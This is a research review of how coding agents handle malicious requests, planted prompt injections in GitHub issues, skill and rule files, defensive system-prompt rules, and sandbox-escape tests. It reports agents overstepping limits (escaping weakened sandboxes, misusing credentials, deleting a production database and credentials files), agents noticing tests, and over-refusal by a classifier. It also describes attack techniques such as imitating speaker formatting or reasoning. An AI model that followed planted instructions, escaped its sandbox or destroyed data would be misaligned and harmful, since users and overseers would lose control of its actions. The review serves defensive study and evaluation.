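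Anthropic's reviewers noticed something similar in long conversations with Mythos 5.1, in which another Claude model played a user following a script written by policy experts. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. The reviewers did not find this pervasive, and the model continued to decline the most dangerous operational steps. These tests were chats, without Claude Code or its tools. Helping too early may well be worse in a coding agent, because the agent may have already run a command by the time the user's purpose becomes clear.

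More steps led to more harm in JAWS-Bench but to better detection in Xu and colleagues' study. Xu and colleagues added a check at every step that only looked for harm, whereas the agents in JAWS-Bench were trying to finish a task. Later steps contain more evidence of harm in both studies, but an agent trying to finish a task doesn't necessarily use it.

### Comparing one refusal rate with another

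Agents accepted 61% of requests in JAWS-Bench's empty folder, while Opus 5 accepted 11% in Claude Code. Agents may have become much safer between 2025 and 2026, but we can't conclude that from these results because the models, harnesses and requests were all different.

To examine how much malicious requests differ, Young and Moody collected 6,675 prompts from eight public datasets, including RedCode, that researchers use to test whether models refuse malicious code requests. Five language models then classified each prompt as a request for either runnable software or harmful knowledge that a person would still have to put to use. By majority vote, 4,748 prompts were requests for software and 1,923 were requests for knowledge, with a few undecided.

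The labels seem reliable. At least four of the five judges agreed on 95% of the prompts, and an earlier panel of entirely different models gave the same label to 94% of the 3,133 prompts that both panels labeled. One judge returned no answer for 123 prompts because the service hosting it rejected them under its content policy. These rejections are a small case of over-refusal, since Young and Moody were only asking for a classification.

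A model's overall refusal rate can change with the mix of the two kinds of request, even if the model stays the same. A hypothetical model that refuses 80% of requests for malicious software and 95% of requests for harmful knowledge would score about 84% on Young and Moody's mixture and 87.5% on an even mixture. The model is equally likely to write malware in both cases, though the higher score makes it look safer. Young and Moody did not test how any model responds to their prompts, but their work makes it possible to report the two rates separately.

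The sets' broad definition of "malicious" is another difficulty. About 2,000 of the prompts come with a plausible professional excuse, such as an audit or a penetration test. Another 1,377 are innocent-looking requests from developers that tend to make a model put links to scam websites into its code. The right response to these requests is to write the program without the scam link. A model that refused would score well on a refusal test but would turn away a developer with an ordinary task. These two groups make up half of the collection. The collection has 160 prompts written for agents, all from RedCode.

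## Do agents resist malicious instructions hidden in files and tool results?

Agents resist some of the malicious instructions that outsiders hide in files and tool results. How many they resist depends on the model, the kind of file and how much the attacker can practise. Attack success rates ranged from zero to 96% across four studies from 2025 and 2026. The user is honest in all four, so judging whether the user's request is acceptable does not help the model.

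### Judging who is speaking

To resist prompt injection, an agent has to judge who wrote an instruction as well as its content. Take the harmless sentence "Run the setup script before you start." If the user types it, the agent should comply. If it appears in the project's setup guide, and the user has asked the agent to get the project working, the agent should probably comply too. But if a stranger has put it in a bug report that the user only wants labelled, the agent should not run the script.

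An agent should stop when a user asks for malware, but when it finds a malicious instruction planted in a file or tool result, it should ignore the instruction, finish the user's task and preferably mention what it found. If it stopped at anything suspicious, anyone who can file a bug report could halt it by planting an instruction there.

The harness's role labels help only partly, because they show how a text arrived, not who wrote it. A style guide the user wrote and one she downloaded from a stranger carry the same label, and she may well want the agent to follow both.

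A model can easily misjudge hidden instructions, because most of them are not attacks. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million items on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The items were mostly issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. The search looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. It found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to AI agents, of which only 43 were attacks. In two thirds of the passages, projects were coordinating their own agents. Others asked contributors' agents to identify themselves, or told an AI reviewer which language to write in. An agent that ignored all hidden text would miss about 52 other notes, most of them legitimate, for each attack it avoided.

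The same text can be configuration if a project's owner writes it and an attack if an outsider does, so Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text that tries to make somebody else's agent act against that person's interests. They used two OpenAI models to screen the hidden text, removed text that GitHub had copied from templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. The models had labelled 1,019 of those items as attacks, but the manual review confirmed only 32. Another 101 were messages from projects to their own agents, which sounded like attacks because they gave orders. The models had also put 11 real attacks in a milder category. The models were given only the hidden text and a little context, whereas a coding agent that reads the whole item has more information but is also doing another task at the same time.

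### Malicious steps in skill files

Authority is especially hard to judge in a skill file. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a particular job. Developers download skills from public marketplaces or copy them between projects, and want the agent to follow them.

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses 471 Linux commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description for every command, and the researchers put the commands and descriptions into skill files as a setup step. They then asked Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code to build a simple web app in a folder that contained one of these files. Both agents could run commands without approval, and each run lasted at most two minutes.

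In 4,786 of 5,629 completed runs, the agents wrote that they would run the malicious command or that they had done so. The rate was 96.1% for Gemini CLI and 74.0% for Qwen Code. Yang and colleagues could confirm that a command ran in only one case, which they attribute to the two-minute time limit and the restrictions of their test environment. The time limit explanation fits poorly with their reason for choosing two minutes, which was that both agents had had time in preliminary runs to run the command or decline it. The study is good evidence that the agents agreed to the malicious step, but it tells us little about how often damage would follow.

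The remaining 843 runs might look like successes for safety training. The researchers sorted them by what the agent wrote.

| What the agent did with the planted step | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned it | 44 | 377 | 421 |
| Mentioned it without agreeing or declining | 50 | 186 | 236 |
| Declined it as unsafe | 17 | 95 | 112 |
| Declined it as irrelevant to the task | 0 | 74 | 74 |
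| Total | 111 | 732 | 843 |

Agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 112 runs, or 13% of failed attacks and 1.99% of all runs. In half of the failed attacks, the agent never mentioned the planted step.

An agent that doesn't run a malicious command hasn't always refused it. An agent that recognised the command as dangerous has at least shown that it can, but one that skipped the setup steps and went straight to the coding might run the same command on a task that gives it more reason to read those steps. The count of refusals may be somewhat low, since an agent can avoid a threat without writing that it noticed one. But some of the runs in which the agent mentioned no threat may also have ended before it reached the command.

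In the 74 runs where Qwen Code called the step irrelevant, it had not recognised an attack, but it had a good reason to decline because the user wanted a web app and the command had nothing to do with one. This is encouraging because checking relevance can stop a malicious command even when the agent suspects nothing, though an attacker can choose a command that suits the task. Qwen Code agreed to only 39% of the commands that send data off the machine, which a simple web app doesn't call for, but to 87% of those for gaining initial access to a system, many of which resemble routine administration. Gemini CLI agreed to at least 88% in nearly every category, so it seems to have done little to judge whether commands were relevant or malicious.

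Qwen Code's figures depend on interpreting output that was sometimes hard to classify. Three small language models judged each run by majority vote, but one counted 22% of the runs as agreement and another counted 95%. A member of the team then labelled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the votes. Those labels put the true rate at about 71%, plus or minus roughly five points, so the majority vote was reasonably accurate, although a single judge could have been badly wrong.

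In the agents' defence, the user had told them to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps, so an agent that ran a setup step was arguably following orders. To avoid running a malicious command, the agent had to notice what the command would do, because knowing who had the authority to instruct it would not have helped.

### What a failed attack looks like from outside

Liu and colleagues tested whether attacks succeed more often when the user's request tells the agent to follow the rule file containing the planted instructions. Their standard request did this, and in a small test on Cursor it led to 15 successful attacks out of 20. Four other requests, including one for a different task, each led to 18 or 19, so the agent apparently found and obeyed the file without being told to by the user. The way the attacker presented the instructions mattered far more. Five versions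 that asked for the same actions in the same kind of file succeeded between 0 and 19 times out of 20.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues tried 314 planted instructions on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, another coding tool with a built-in agent. They recorded the commands each agent ran, which is better evidence of harmful action than a statement of intent. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the results by hand. They found that the software had identified successful attacks with 99% accuracy, and that about 90% of those attacks had carried out the whole intended action.

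The researchers divided the failures into three groups: agents that ran no commands, agents that ran only ordinary development commands, and a few that started the malicious job without finishing it. The table gives the results for two set-ups on the same project.

| Outcome | Cursor, choosing the model itself | Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 83.4% | 41.1% |
| Agent ran no commands | 12.1% | 11.5% |
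| Agent ran only ordinary commands | 4.5% | 44.9% |
| Agent started but didn't finish | 0% | 2.5% |

Liu and colleagues rightly call none of these groups "refused". They had no access to the agents' conversations, so they could observe what happened on the machine but not why. An agent that ran only ordinary commands may have spotted the attack and worked around it, or it may have paid no attention to that part of the file. An agent that started the malicious job and ran out of time had not resisted.

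Even if an agent runs no harmful commands during a task, it can write one into the project's source code, which it or the developer will probably run later. In a separate test, the agent followed planted instructions to do this in 88% of 314 attempts.

In one case, some of the agent's reasoning was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in Cursor, described a planted step as a sensitive operation and asked the user to review the commands. It then proposed them anyway, saying the user's instructions required them, because it had mistaken the attacker's words for the user's.

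Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about three quarters of the time in Cursor and 41% of the time in Copilot. With 314 attacks in each set-up, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Developers train models to resist these attacks, but how well a model resists evidently also depends on the harness, perhaps on its system prompt.

### When attackers can try again

In both studies, the researchers wrote the attacks in advance and tried each one once per set-up, whereas real attackers can revise an attack that fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with $40,000 in prizes. Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a comment in a code file. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action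 and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user.

Every model failed to resist some of the attacks. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, it was 2.51% in the coding scenarios, 3.13% for agents that operate a graphical interface, and 4.82% for agents that use other tools, such as email or home automation. The organisers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions and suggest that these may resemble the models' safety training more closely than the other scenarios do. If so, part of the resistance comes from familiarity, and an agent could do worse on material unlike its training.

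These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because an attack was also counted as a failure if the agent's reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%. Concealment matters less when the action is a destructive command, because a user who learns from the final reply that the agent has deleted a database learns too late to prevent it.

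But the participants had advantages that most attackers lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked for providers' extra filters to be switched off, and most of the models answered without reasoning first. Kimi K2, the only model tested both ways, followed 35% of a set of replayed attacks without reasoning and 30% with it.

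The success rate per attempt also depends on the attackers' skill, because a beginner's first try counts as much as an expert's best one. The number of scenarios that participants beat is at least as informative. They beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, which suggests that persistent attackers can succeed even when the rate per attempt is low.

More capable models were not reliably safer, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.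 Developers can change how they train their models, but training against prompt injection doesn't guarantee robustness. One of the 13 models tested was Meta's SecAlign-70B, which shares its name with a method of training models against prompt injection, and the researchers place it among the open models that were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

Some of the more effective attacks tried to mislead the model about who was speaking. The Claude and GPT models were particularly susceptible to text that imitated the formatting used to separate speakers. Models from all the main groups were susceptible to text that imitated their own reasoning. These attacks work when a model judges the source of a passage by how it looks instead of by the label the harness gave it.

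Training seems to stop the easier attacks first. The researchers replayed 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, which is much less resistant to such attacks, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks that still work after good training therefore seem to exploit a weakness that many models share, presumably in how they learn to follow instructions.

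All of the competing models date from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came out too late to compete, but in the replays it followed 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This probably overstates the improvement, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

### Attacks that people have actually posted

Nakibly and Babo tested five newer models on the 43 attacks that they had found on GitHub. Nineteen of the attacks were meant to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 to use the agent for some side job, and 8 to forge its verdict, for example by making it approve an issue that it was supposed to screen. Each model had a short system prompt suited to the job that the attacker had targeted, and four tools, including one for shell commands. The researchers recorded the tool calls that each model requested but did not carry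 them out. They also ran every case without the hidden text to check whether that text had caused the requests.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out a planted instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 8 of the 43 planted instructions, one of them only partly. These included half of the attempts to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Attempts to forge a verdict may be harder to recognise because an agent that sorts issues routinely applies labels but has little reason to send an access token anywhere. Operators tend to choose small, fast models for work that runs on every new issue, so they are likely to pick the least resistant model for the job most exposed to text from strangers.

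The four models with perfect scores achieved them in different ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered in all 43 cases and pointed out the attack in only 3. In the other 40, it may have recognised the attack without mentioning it, or just continued with the task. Sonnet pointed out the attack in 24 cases and returned no answer in 16. Opus returned no answer in 22 cases and never pointed out an attack. An empty answer stops the attack but leaves the user's task undone, and Opus still returned no answer in 6 cases after the researchers removed the hidden text. It isn't clear from the outside whether the model declined to answer or a filter at the provider blocked the response.

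Nakibly and Babo acknowledge that the experiment has limits. Each model gave only one response per case, so a model counted as resisting if it began by reading a file, even if it would have obeyed the attacker in its next step. The tools were simulated, and the system prompts only approximated those of the projects under attack. The sample is also small. Zero successes in 43 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and the actual trials were not independent, because 11 of the attacks were the same issue, posted by one account in 11 places.

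These attackers also could not adapt their attacks to the models in the test. They had posted nearly all of the attacks before Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, and none of them could revise an attempt that failed on it. The participants in the competition could revise failed attempts, and they beat every model they faced. The clean results are good evidence that recent models resist the attacks now in circulation, but little evidence that they would resist an attacker who can practise on the same model.

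### When the agent reads nothing hostile

In all of these experiments, the malicious instruction or command was in the text the agent received. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network showed in June 2026 that the harmful content can be absent from everything the agent reads before it acts.

Because the agent could not be responding to the harmful content in such a case, it would refuse malicious and honest projects with the same setup instructions equally often, just as it does the criminal and the bank's engineer who type the same request. If 1 in 10,000 unfamiliar projects were malicious in this way, an agent that refused half of all their setup steps would turn away about 10,000 honest projects for every attack it stopped. Refusing more often would stop more attacks, but the ratio would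 stay the same.

Training an agent to inspect code before running it would not solve the problem either, because the files it inspected would be clean. The agent might notice something odd in the output and warn the user, but only after the command had run. At best, a model could learn to recognise when a step will bring in code it can't see, and ask the user before going on. But developers install outside code so often that many would soon approve such requests without reading them.

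The Mozilla researchers recommend that coding agents show what a command will execute, instead of evaluating only its text. This would mean changing the harness to find the code missing from that text and show it to the model or the user before anything runs.

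## How much does a rule in the system prompt change?

In experiments from 2026, adding a rule to the system prompt cut harmful or unauthorised actions by anywhere from a third to more than nine tenths. The effect depended on the model, the wording and how closely the rule matched the situation.

Much of this evidence is about overstepping, so it shows how reliably agents follow a rule, but not whether they would recognise a malicious command.

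### How a model learns to rank instructions

A system prompt has no special authority over a model that has only been pretrained. It is just the first text in the input. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the operator's system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool results and other outside text. A model should follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflict with them.

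The researchers trained a model on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. So if a web page tells an agent to email a file to a stranger, the agent should act as if that sentence weren't on the page.

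Training a model to rank instructions by their source helps only when instructions conflict. If a stranger's bug report says to run a script and the system prompt doesn't mention scripts, the report contradicts no higher-ranked instruction, so the model has to rely on its general sense of what the user wants. Much of the effect of a specific rule, such as one against running code from bug reports, probably comes from creating a conflict that the training can resolve.

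The model also has to identify the rank of each piece of text. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, some attacks worked by imitating the formatting that marks who is speaking, which suggests that the models of 2025 still assigned rank partly by appearance.

A rule in the system prompt may also lose influence over a long session. The harness sends the system prompt with every model call, so the rule remains when a summary replaces the user's early messages, but it may be only a few lines among hundreds of tool results. In the closest measurement from 2026, by Asif and colleagues, agents sometimes complied after initially refusing. Those results reflect pressure from a simulated user as well as session length, so they don't show how quickly length alone weakens a rule.

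### Why a rule is not a permission

A rule in the system prompt takes effect only if the model follows it, however well the model has learned the ranking. If the model breaks the rule, the harness runs the command unless a permission blocks it.

According to Exame (2026), Anthropic states in its documentation for managed agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control, and warns that an agent may try another route after meeting a block. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explains that credentials can't leak from a sandbox they never entered, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself.

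Rules do have one advantage over permissions, in that they can refer to purposes. "Use only the credentials that belong to this task" is a clear instruction to a model, but a harness that matches commands against patterns can't identify those credentials.

### When the user states the limits

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures how far agents overstep the user's effective mandate, meaning what a reasonable user would think they had authorised. Its judges score this separately from how much harm the extra actions could do, so deleting a failing test to finish a job counts as overstepping even if the damage is easy to undo.

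In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user states explicitly what the agent is allowed to do. In one scenario, the user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the project's production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents in this example destroyed the credentials.

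Every scenario came in two versions whose prompts were identical to the last character, except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent" that stated what the user had authorised. The block was part of the user's request rather than the system prompt, so the experiment measures the effect of stating a limit, not the effect of giving it the highest priority.

With the block, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the paired scenarios. Without it, the rate was 17.1%.

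That comparison probably rests on only 70 to 76 scenarios, of which 12 or 13 make up the 17.1%. Qu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00024, which their test gives if 12 or 13 scenarios changed for the worse and none for the better. Zero failures in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so the block may not have fully protected even Claude Code. The direction of the effect is much better supported. The whole study has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, and leaving out the block raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model that the researchers ran in more than one harness.

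Qu and colleagues warn test designers that if the prompt states the limits, the agent only has to check its actions against the text, so the test no longer measures whether the agent can infer limits for itself. Operators could find the same result encouraging, because it shows that agents usually respect written limits.

A rule can protect the credentials only if somebody writes it. To write a specific one, the user would have to remember that the credentials file existed and mattered, and a user who remembered that might not need to rely on the agent's discretion. The operator who writes the system prompt knows even less about the folder. A general rule, such as one against deleting any file without being sure of its purpose, would cover the case, but the agent would then have to judge what counts as being sure.

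The harness, the program that runs the model, made a larger difference than the consent block. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and higher in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which ran with their permission checks off. The harnesses also differ in their prompts and tools, so permission checks may not account for the whole gap.

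### What one sentence can do

A single sentence can almost reverse an agent's behaviour, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). The experiment used 40 projects in which AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, was out of date and conflicted with the code. Wherever they conflicted, the agent had to follow one or the other.

The agents followed the existing code in 4.2% of 720 choices without the added sentence and in 91.4% with it. Without the sentence, Claude Code sided with the code in 7.5% of its choices and Codex in only 0.8%. With it, Claude Code did so in 94.4% and Codex in 88.3%.

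The sentence may have had such a large effect because nobody in this experiment was malicious and no choice was plainly dangerous. The agents had no strong tendency to overcome and only needed to know which of two reasonable sources took priority. Using a rule to keep an agent from taking the easiest way to finish its task is harder.

The runs without the sentence also show that an agent can cause damage by following outdated instructions. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file, removing a median of 198 lines from existing files. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence. A rule that was correct when written may be harmful a year later, and an agent that follows rules faithfully is more likely to do that harm.

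### A rule against copying planted code

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested rules against actual malicious code, using agents that build up a library of their own tools. Given a new task, such an agent retrieves similar tools from the library, reads them, and often writes a new one modelled on them. If a retrieved tool contains malicious code, the agent may copy that code into the new tool, store it, and run it on later tasks, even after the attacker's original has been removed.

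The researchers added eight malicious tools to a library of 232 harmless ones, with text that made copying the malicious code look like a requirement. They ran six models on 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. The agents wrote a new malicious tool into the library on 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks, depending on the model.

The researchers then added four lines to the system prompt, telling the agent to treat demands to reproduce code as untrusted content and to refuse to copy the code. In the main attack, the rate fell to 1.8% or less for every model, and none of the copied code contacted the attacker's simulated server. The rate was also 0.7% or less when they moved the attack to Claude Code and OpenHands. The worst remaining result was 6.7%, from one model on a group of 15 tasks, where the attack worked once.

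The content of the rule mattered more than its phrasing. Reworded versions kept the rate near zero as long as they included the instruction to refuse. Without it, the rate moved back towards its original level. Apparently, telling a model to refuse is more effective than only telling it that something is suspicious.

This is the best result for any rule against malicious code in these studies, but the conditions were favourable. The rule described exactly the recognisable kind of text that the attack relied on. The model only had to notice an instruction to copy the text, without working out that the code was malicious. Even without such an instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied malicious code on 11.1% of tasks because it was a convenient template for a new tool. Tasks in the main experiment were also limited to 15 steps, so the result is weak evidence about a session of several hundred. Wu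 and colleagues call the rule a soft control that depends on the model.

### One policy for many kinds of attack

An operator usually doesn't know which attack to expect. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team at the same university, addresses this by generating security policies from collections of known attacks and records of agents' earlier failures. The operator puts the whole policy in the system prompt before the session starts. Wu and colleagues chose not to have the agent load the policy only when it seems relevant, because a malicious first request might persuade the agent to skip it.

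The experiment tested six models on RedCode, a benchmark of risky commands and harmful programs. The policies all had the same maximum length but covered different numbers of attack types. The table shows how often the agents carried out the harmful action in the part of RedCode that involves running code.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| One policy for all types of attack | 43.6% |
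| Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests | 42.7% |
| One policy for a group of related types | 36.2% |
| One policy for a single type, known in advance | 14.5% |

The general policy, which most operators would have to use, prevented about a third of the successful attacks. The agent still carried out 43.6% of harmful actions, so it is not safe to leave alone with a malicious user. The policy for a single type of attack did far better, but operators can choose it only if they can predict from the job which type is likely.

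The general policy does worse than the specialised ones partly because it has to cover many types of attack within a fixed length, so each gets less detail. The way the policy is written also matters. When the researchers combined text from the specialised policies within the same length, instead of having the method write a general policy from scratch, they closed 59% of the gap. That suggests a better general policy would bring the attack success rate down to around 26%.

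The same general policy worked much better against requests to write malware than against requests to run harmful commands. A judge's average severity score for the agents' output fell from 3.37 to 0.58 on a scale up to 10. The difference may be because a request for malware usually states its purpose, while a harmful command can look much like routine administration.

### Rules for staying inside the sandbox

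Anthropic's Siren evaluation comes closest to testing whether current models follow rules when breaking those rules would help them with a task. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something outside each sandbox that would help with the task. The tasks are innocent and no attacker tells the model to leave, so Siren measures whether models overstep without being told to.

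Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) adds that the experiment has over 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandboxes, each with an easy-to-find flaw. The tasks are ordinary system administration, and the model can't finish some of them without leaving the sandbox. The item outside might be a credential, an important file or an imitation of an internet service. Some prompts add urgency or ask for a thorough search, but AI judges discarded any that gave permission to leave. The models ran without the extra safeguards of the released products.

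Siren distinguishes between looking or reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and misusing it, which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. Exame reports misuse in 25.8% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. The rate was between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, but these four still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

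Anthropic then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt. Among other things, the rules forbade the model to read host files outside its workspace or use credentials unrelated to the task, and told it to stop and report when it lacked access it needed. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often with these additions. The newest models did so in at most about 2% of scenarios, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter.

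Even the smallest reduction in the range, 68%, leaves about a third of the original rate, so these numbers imply that Mythos 5 reached outside in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more before it had the rules. The rules prevented most of its escapes, but it still broke explicit instructions more often than some of the newest models broke unstated ones.

The scores behind a model's choices help explain this. Suppose one of the newest models went from leaving 32% of the time to 2%. In the two-option model of a single choice, at temperature 1, the rules would have raised the score for staying inside by about 3.1 relative to leaving. The same change would reduce a 75% rate of leaving to about 12%. Mythos 5 ended at about twice that, so the rules seem to have affected it less, but even with an equal effect it would still have left much more often than the other model. This is only a rough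 guide, because a rate across 1,700 different scenarios is not the probability of one choice. An operator can't make up for a model's bad behavior just by writing a rule that works on a better-behaved model.

Anthropic can't fully explain why the newer models behave better. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that the company added training against crossing boundaries, using examples and reinforcement learning. According to Infobae, Anthropic doesn't think this training is enough to explain Mythos 5.2's better behavior.

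According to Clubic, the four newest models raised the possibility of a test in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the two older ones did so in 29% to 36%. The researchers don't know whether this reasoning made the models more careful or whether the same training produced both. Rules about staying in a sandbox might themselves make a scenario look like a test, and some of their benefit would then disappear in ordinary work. Anthropic says that none of these rates estimates how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

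### An explicit instruction that failed

In the best-known real case, from July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online coding service, when the agent deleted his production database. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. Lemkin said he had declared a freeze on changes and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission.

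Lemkin's case shows that a clear, repeated instruction can fail even when a single failure is enough to lose the data. The agent had the access it needed to delete the data, and only the instructions guarded against that. Lemkin gave them in conversation, so the case doesn't directly test a rule in the system prompt. The destructive command was also the agent's own idea, so the case isn't evidence of a failure to detect malice.

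One incident doesn't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents obeyed similar instructions that month. Siren suggests that the better current models would break such a rule much less often than the agents of 2025. But breaking it in 2% of scenarios would still be too often for an operator with one production database.

### What the rules cost

Defensive rules seem to interfere very little with ordinary programming. Wu and colleagues gave agents with SkillShield policies 731 descriptions of ordinary programming tasks, and on average the agents refused 0.14% of them on safety grounds, or about one task in 731. The rate was at most 0.68% in 32 of the 36 configurations.

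That is encouraging for someone fixing a bug but less so for the bank's engineer who needs to prove that a weakness is real. A test of ordinary programming tasks can't detect the kind of over-refusal that appeared in the Claude Code misuse test, because hardly any of the tasks resemble an attack. The researchers also measured only whether agents with the policies refused their work, not whether they finished it.

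In EVOMAL, the four-line rule made no statistically significant difference to the share of tasks that agents completed, but a task counted as complete if the agent submitted any answer within the step limit, even a wrong one. The rule also reduced the copying of harmless code by up to 11.7 percentage points. These agents learn by copying good code, so that loss could add up over many tasks even if it doesn't affect any particular one.

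A rule against overstepping is more likely to lead to unfinished work and extra questions. Some of Siren's tasks are impossible without leaving the sandbox, and a model that follows the rules has to stop and say so. That is the right outcome, but it may displease a user who comes back hours later to find the task unfinished. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* explicitly leaves refusals and needless questions out of its score, so an agent could do very well on that measure by asking about everything. An operator who wrote rules only to minimise overstepping would end up with such an agent.

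Anthropic made stopping more useful by giving the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox. Infobae reports that the tool lowered the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. A permitted way to act on what it has found may be easier for a model to follow than a rule that only forbids things. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that misuse fell to 0% for five of the six models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 when Anthropic combined the rules, the reporting tools and a check on each action before it runs. Because that check can block an action regardless of what the model decides, the combined results are weak evidence of what the rules could do alone.

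### Attackers who know about the rule

EVOMAL is the only one of these studies that tested its rule against attacks modified to evade it. The researchers renamed parts of the planted code, rephrased the demand to copy it, and hid the malicious code inside code that the tool needed to work. The rule kept the attacks' success rate at 1.3% or less. This counts in the rule's favour, because a rule that only matched certain words would have failed the renaming test.

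But the researchers who designed the rule also came up with the changes. They assume that the attacker publishes a few tools in advance and can't see the system prompt or the agent's responses. The test therefore leaves out the kind of repeated revision that beat every model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

SkillShield's policies did less well on an easier test, in which Wu and colleagues disguised malicious requests in two fixed ways not tailored to the policies. The policies remained effective against requests to write malware. Under role-play framings, however, the general policy lost its advantage over other defences in preventing harmful commands, although the policies for a single type of attack still beat the best alternative by 12 percentage points. An attacker who tailors a disguise to a particular policy can probably weaken its protection further.

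Keeping the system prompt secret is unlikely to help for long. Wu and colleagues assume that attackers know the method and have seen examples of its policies, and they note that users may be able to infer what a system prompt contains. Attackers don't need to read the prompt, because anyone who can install the same coding agent can try attacks on a private copy, with the same rules in place, until one works.

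## What does a small failure rate become over many attempts?

A failure rate below 1% can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of success. In July 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection as a coding agent. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The overall rate alone doesn't determine how risk grows with repeated attempts, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

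### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and k in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker needs only one success, so the k-attempt success rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts works, is

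1 − (1 − p)^k

If the failure rate p is 0.56%, the chance of at least one failure is 5.5% over 10 attempts, 43% over 100 and 67% over 200. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then more slowly. For any small p, it is about 63% after 1/p attempts, which is about 179 attempts here.

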